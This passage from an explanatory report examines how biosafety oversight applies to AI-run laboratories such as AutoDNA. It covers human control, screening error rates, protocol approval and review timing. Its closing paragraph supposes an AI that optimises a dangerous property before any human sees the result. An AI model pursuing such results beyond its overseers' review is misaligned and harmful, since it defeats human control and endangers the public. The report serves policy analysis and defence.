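AutoDNA is a shorter demonstration that is more relevant to experiment selection. It improved a method of making DNA over several rounds, and the method's yield matched a published result that human experts had optimised. People did not have to define the full range of options beforehand, so a committee reviewing that campaign would not have had a complete list of what the AI might try.

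Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that AutoDNA still relied on people in other ways: they built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. Turner adds that the AutoDNA paper neither establishes that a novice could use the system for dangerous work nor measures how much it would help one.

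Before AutoDNA runs code on the instruments, it tests the code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks equipment positions and settings. In one case, the simulation caught code that would have taken a reading before the sample container was in the instrument. The limits in Safe-SDL and the design checks that Smith and colleagues used for GPT-5 also test an instruction against written rules before it reaches the equipment. Checks like AutoDNA's can prevent a wasted run or a collision, but correct code for a harmful experiment would pass them.

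### The dispute over human control

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. In remarks to *Nature* that Turner quotes, Lucks said a user sets up the operation and then can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan. Chen's suggestions included steps that a person must explicitly authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

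In reply, Chen accepts much of the objection but does not specify which steps would need authorisation. A person could not sensibly approve an operation every minute for eight days. Approving each stage or each new design would be more practical, but it would help only if that person could tell a dangerous design from a safe one. Similarly, the ability to pause an experiment helps only if somebody recognises a reason to pause it.

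James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, wrote a commentary accompanying the paper. His main point about safety, as Turner quotes it, is that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". Operational safety means the equipment works as intended and nobody has an accident. Biosecurity means keeping dangerous materials and knowledge from people who might misuse them. Zou recommends screening experiments before laboratories run them, particularly as autonomous laboratories become available to more users.

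An IBC already does part of this, but it relies on an investigator whom the institution knows and can hold responsible. A laboratory that takes requests from many outside users has less information about who they are and what they want. Turner therefore recommends screening, access controls, and good records of who authorised each piece of work.

### Can software screen the proposals?

Automated screening would be fast enough to keep up with an AI, but even an accurate screen could produce many false alarms. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, and the screen catches 95% of dangerous proposals but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 101 of every 10,000 proposals, of which on average about one would be dangerous. People would have to examine all 101, and after dozens of false alarms they might miss the dangerous one.

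Two tests provide some evidence on both kinds of error. Co-Scientist's classifiers made no mistakes in their preliminary test, but the filter on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked more than half of the published experiments in the forecasting test by Tu and colleagues. Neither test involved screening individual experiments in a laboratory campaign.

Screening only the research goal also happens too early to cover what the AI chooses later. Turner wants evaluations of complete systems, whose agents can act as well as write text, to check whether the screening detects risky or prohibited experiments and classifies them correctly. Turner also points to three reports the research institute RAND published in 2026, including one on whether software barriers could restrict AI agents' use of biological tools. The reports are studies, not binding rules for laboratories.

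Companies that supply synthetic DNA can also screen orders, and they can do so without knowing whether a person or an AI chose the experiment. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking US lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders, as Nextgov reported. But a laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA does, would need its own equivalent check.

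### Does approving a protocol fit an AI-run campaign?

A biosafety committee approves a protocol that covers a range of work, rather than each day's experiment. This suits a campaign of AI-chosen experiments fairly well, because the committee's reasoning may hold for hundreds of them if the AI varies only the temperature and the amounts of approved materials. The researcher who approved the dye-making agent's limits once and then let it work for hours did much the same thing.

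The approval stops being reliable when the AI proposes something outside that range. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* says investigators must notify the biosafety officer of changes to their research. That works when a scientist decides to make a change and knows it is one. In a closed loop, the AI may choose a new gene or organism as just another option, so the laboratory needs a way to recognise that this choice needs fresh approval. Checking against a list of permitted materials can catch an unlisted organism, but not a new combination of permitted materials that is more dangerous than its parts, which the Guidelines specifically warn about.

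Some AI-run work would not reach a committee. NIH counts research as started only when someone puts recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids into organisms, cells or viruses. AutoDNA's demonstrations included no such step, so they would probably not have needed prior approval even at an American university. This is reasonable given the risks of those experiments, but a laboratory could gain long experience with autonomous campaigns before any biosafety committee had reviewed one.

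The July policy has a similar gap in timing. It applies to a computer-designed agent when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Scientists usually write a proposal before the research starts, but an AI in a closed loop may design an agent halfway through and send the design straight to the instruments. The duty to keep assessing the research would still apply, but no new proposal would prompt anyone to reassess it.

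A long campaign can also make unlikely outcomes matter. Suppose each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous result, which experts might well call highly unlikely. Over 500 independent experiments, the chance of at least one dangerous result is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A reviewer who considered the experiments one at a time could exclude them all from the policy, even though the risk of the whole campaign would be a good reason to send it for outside review.

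Outside review can also take far longer than an AI's experiments. The national body has up to 90 days for an ordinary case and 30 for an urgent one, while the physics agent described earlier ran an experiment about every eight minutes. A laboratory could not wait for the national body to review each new idea, so the reviewers would have to judge the range of possible experiments at the start, when they know least about which ones the AI will choose.

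The policy's protection against surprises depends on the principal investigator noticing them. In the mousepox study, people saw that vaccinated mice were dying and understood what it meant. In a closed loop, the software receives the result first and may choose and run the next experiment before anyone looks at that result. If the AI's objective rewards the dangerous property, the AI will treat the result as a success and try to improve on it. The investigator has 24 hours to report such a result and could lose federal funding for failing to recognise it, but AutoDNA's longest run lasted more than eight days.
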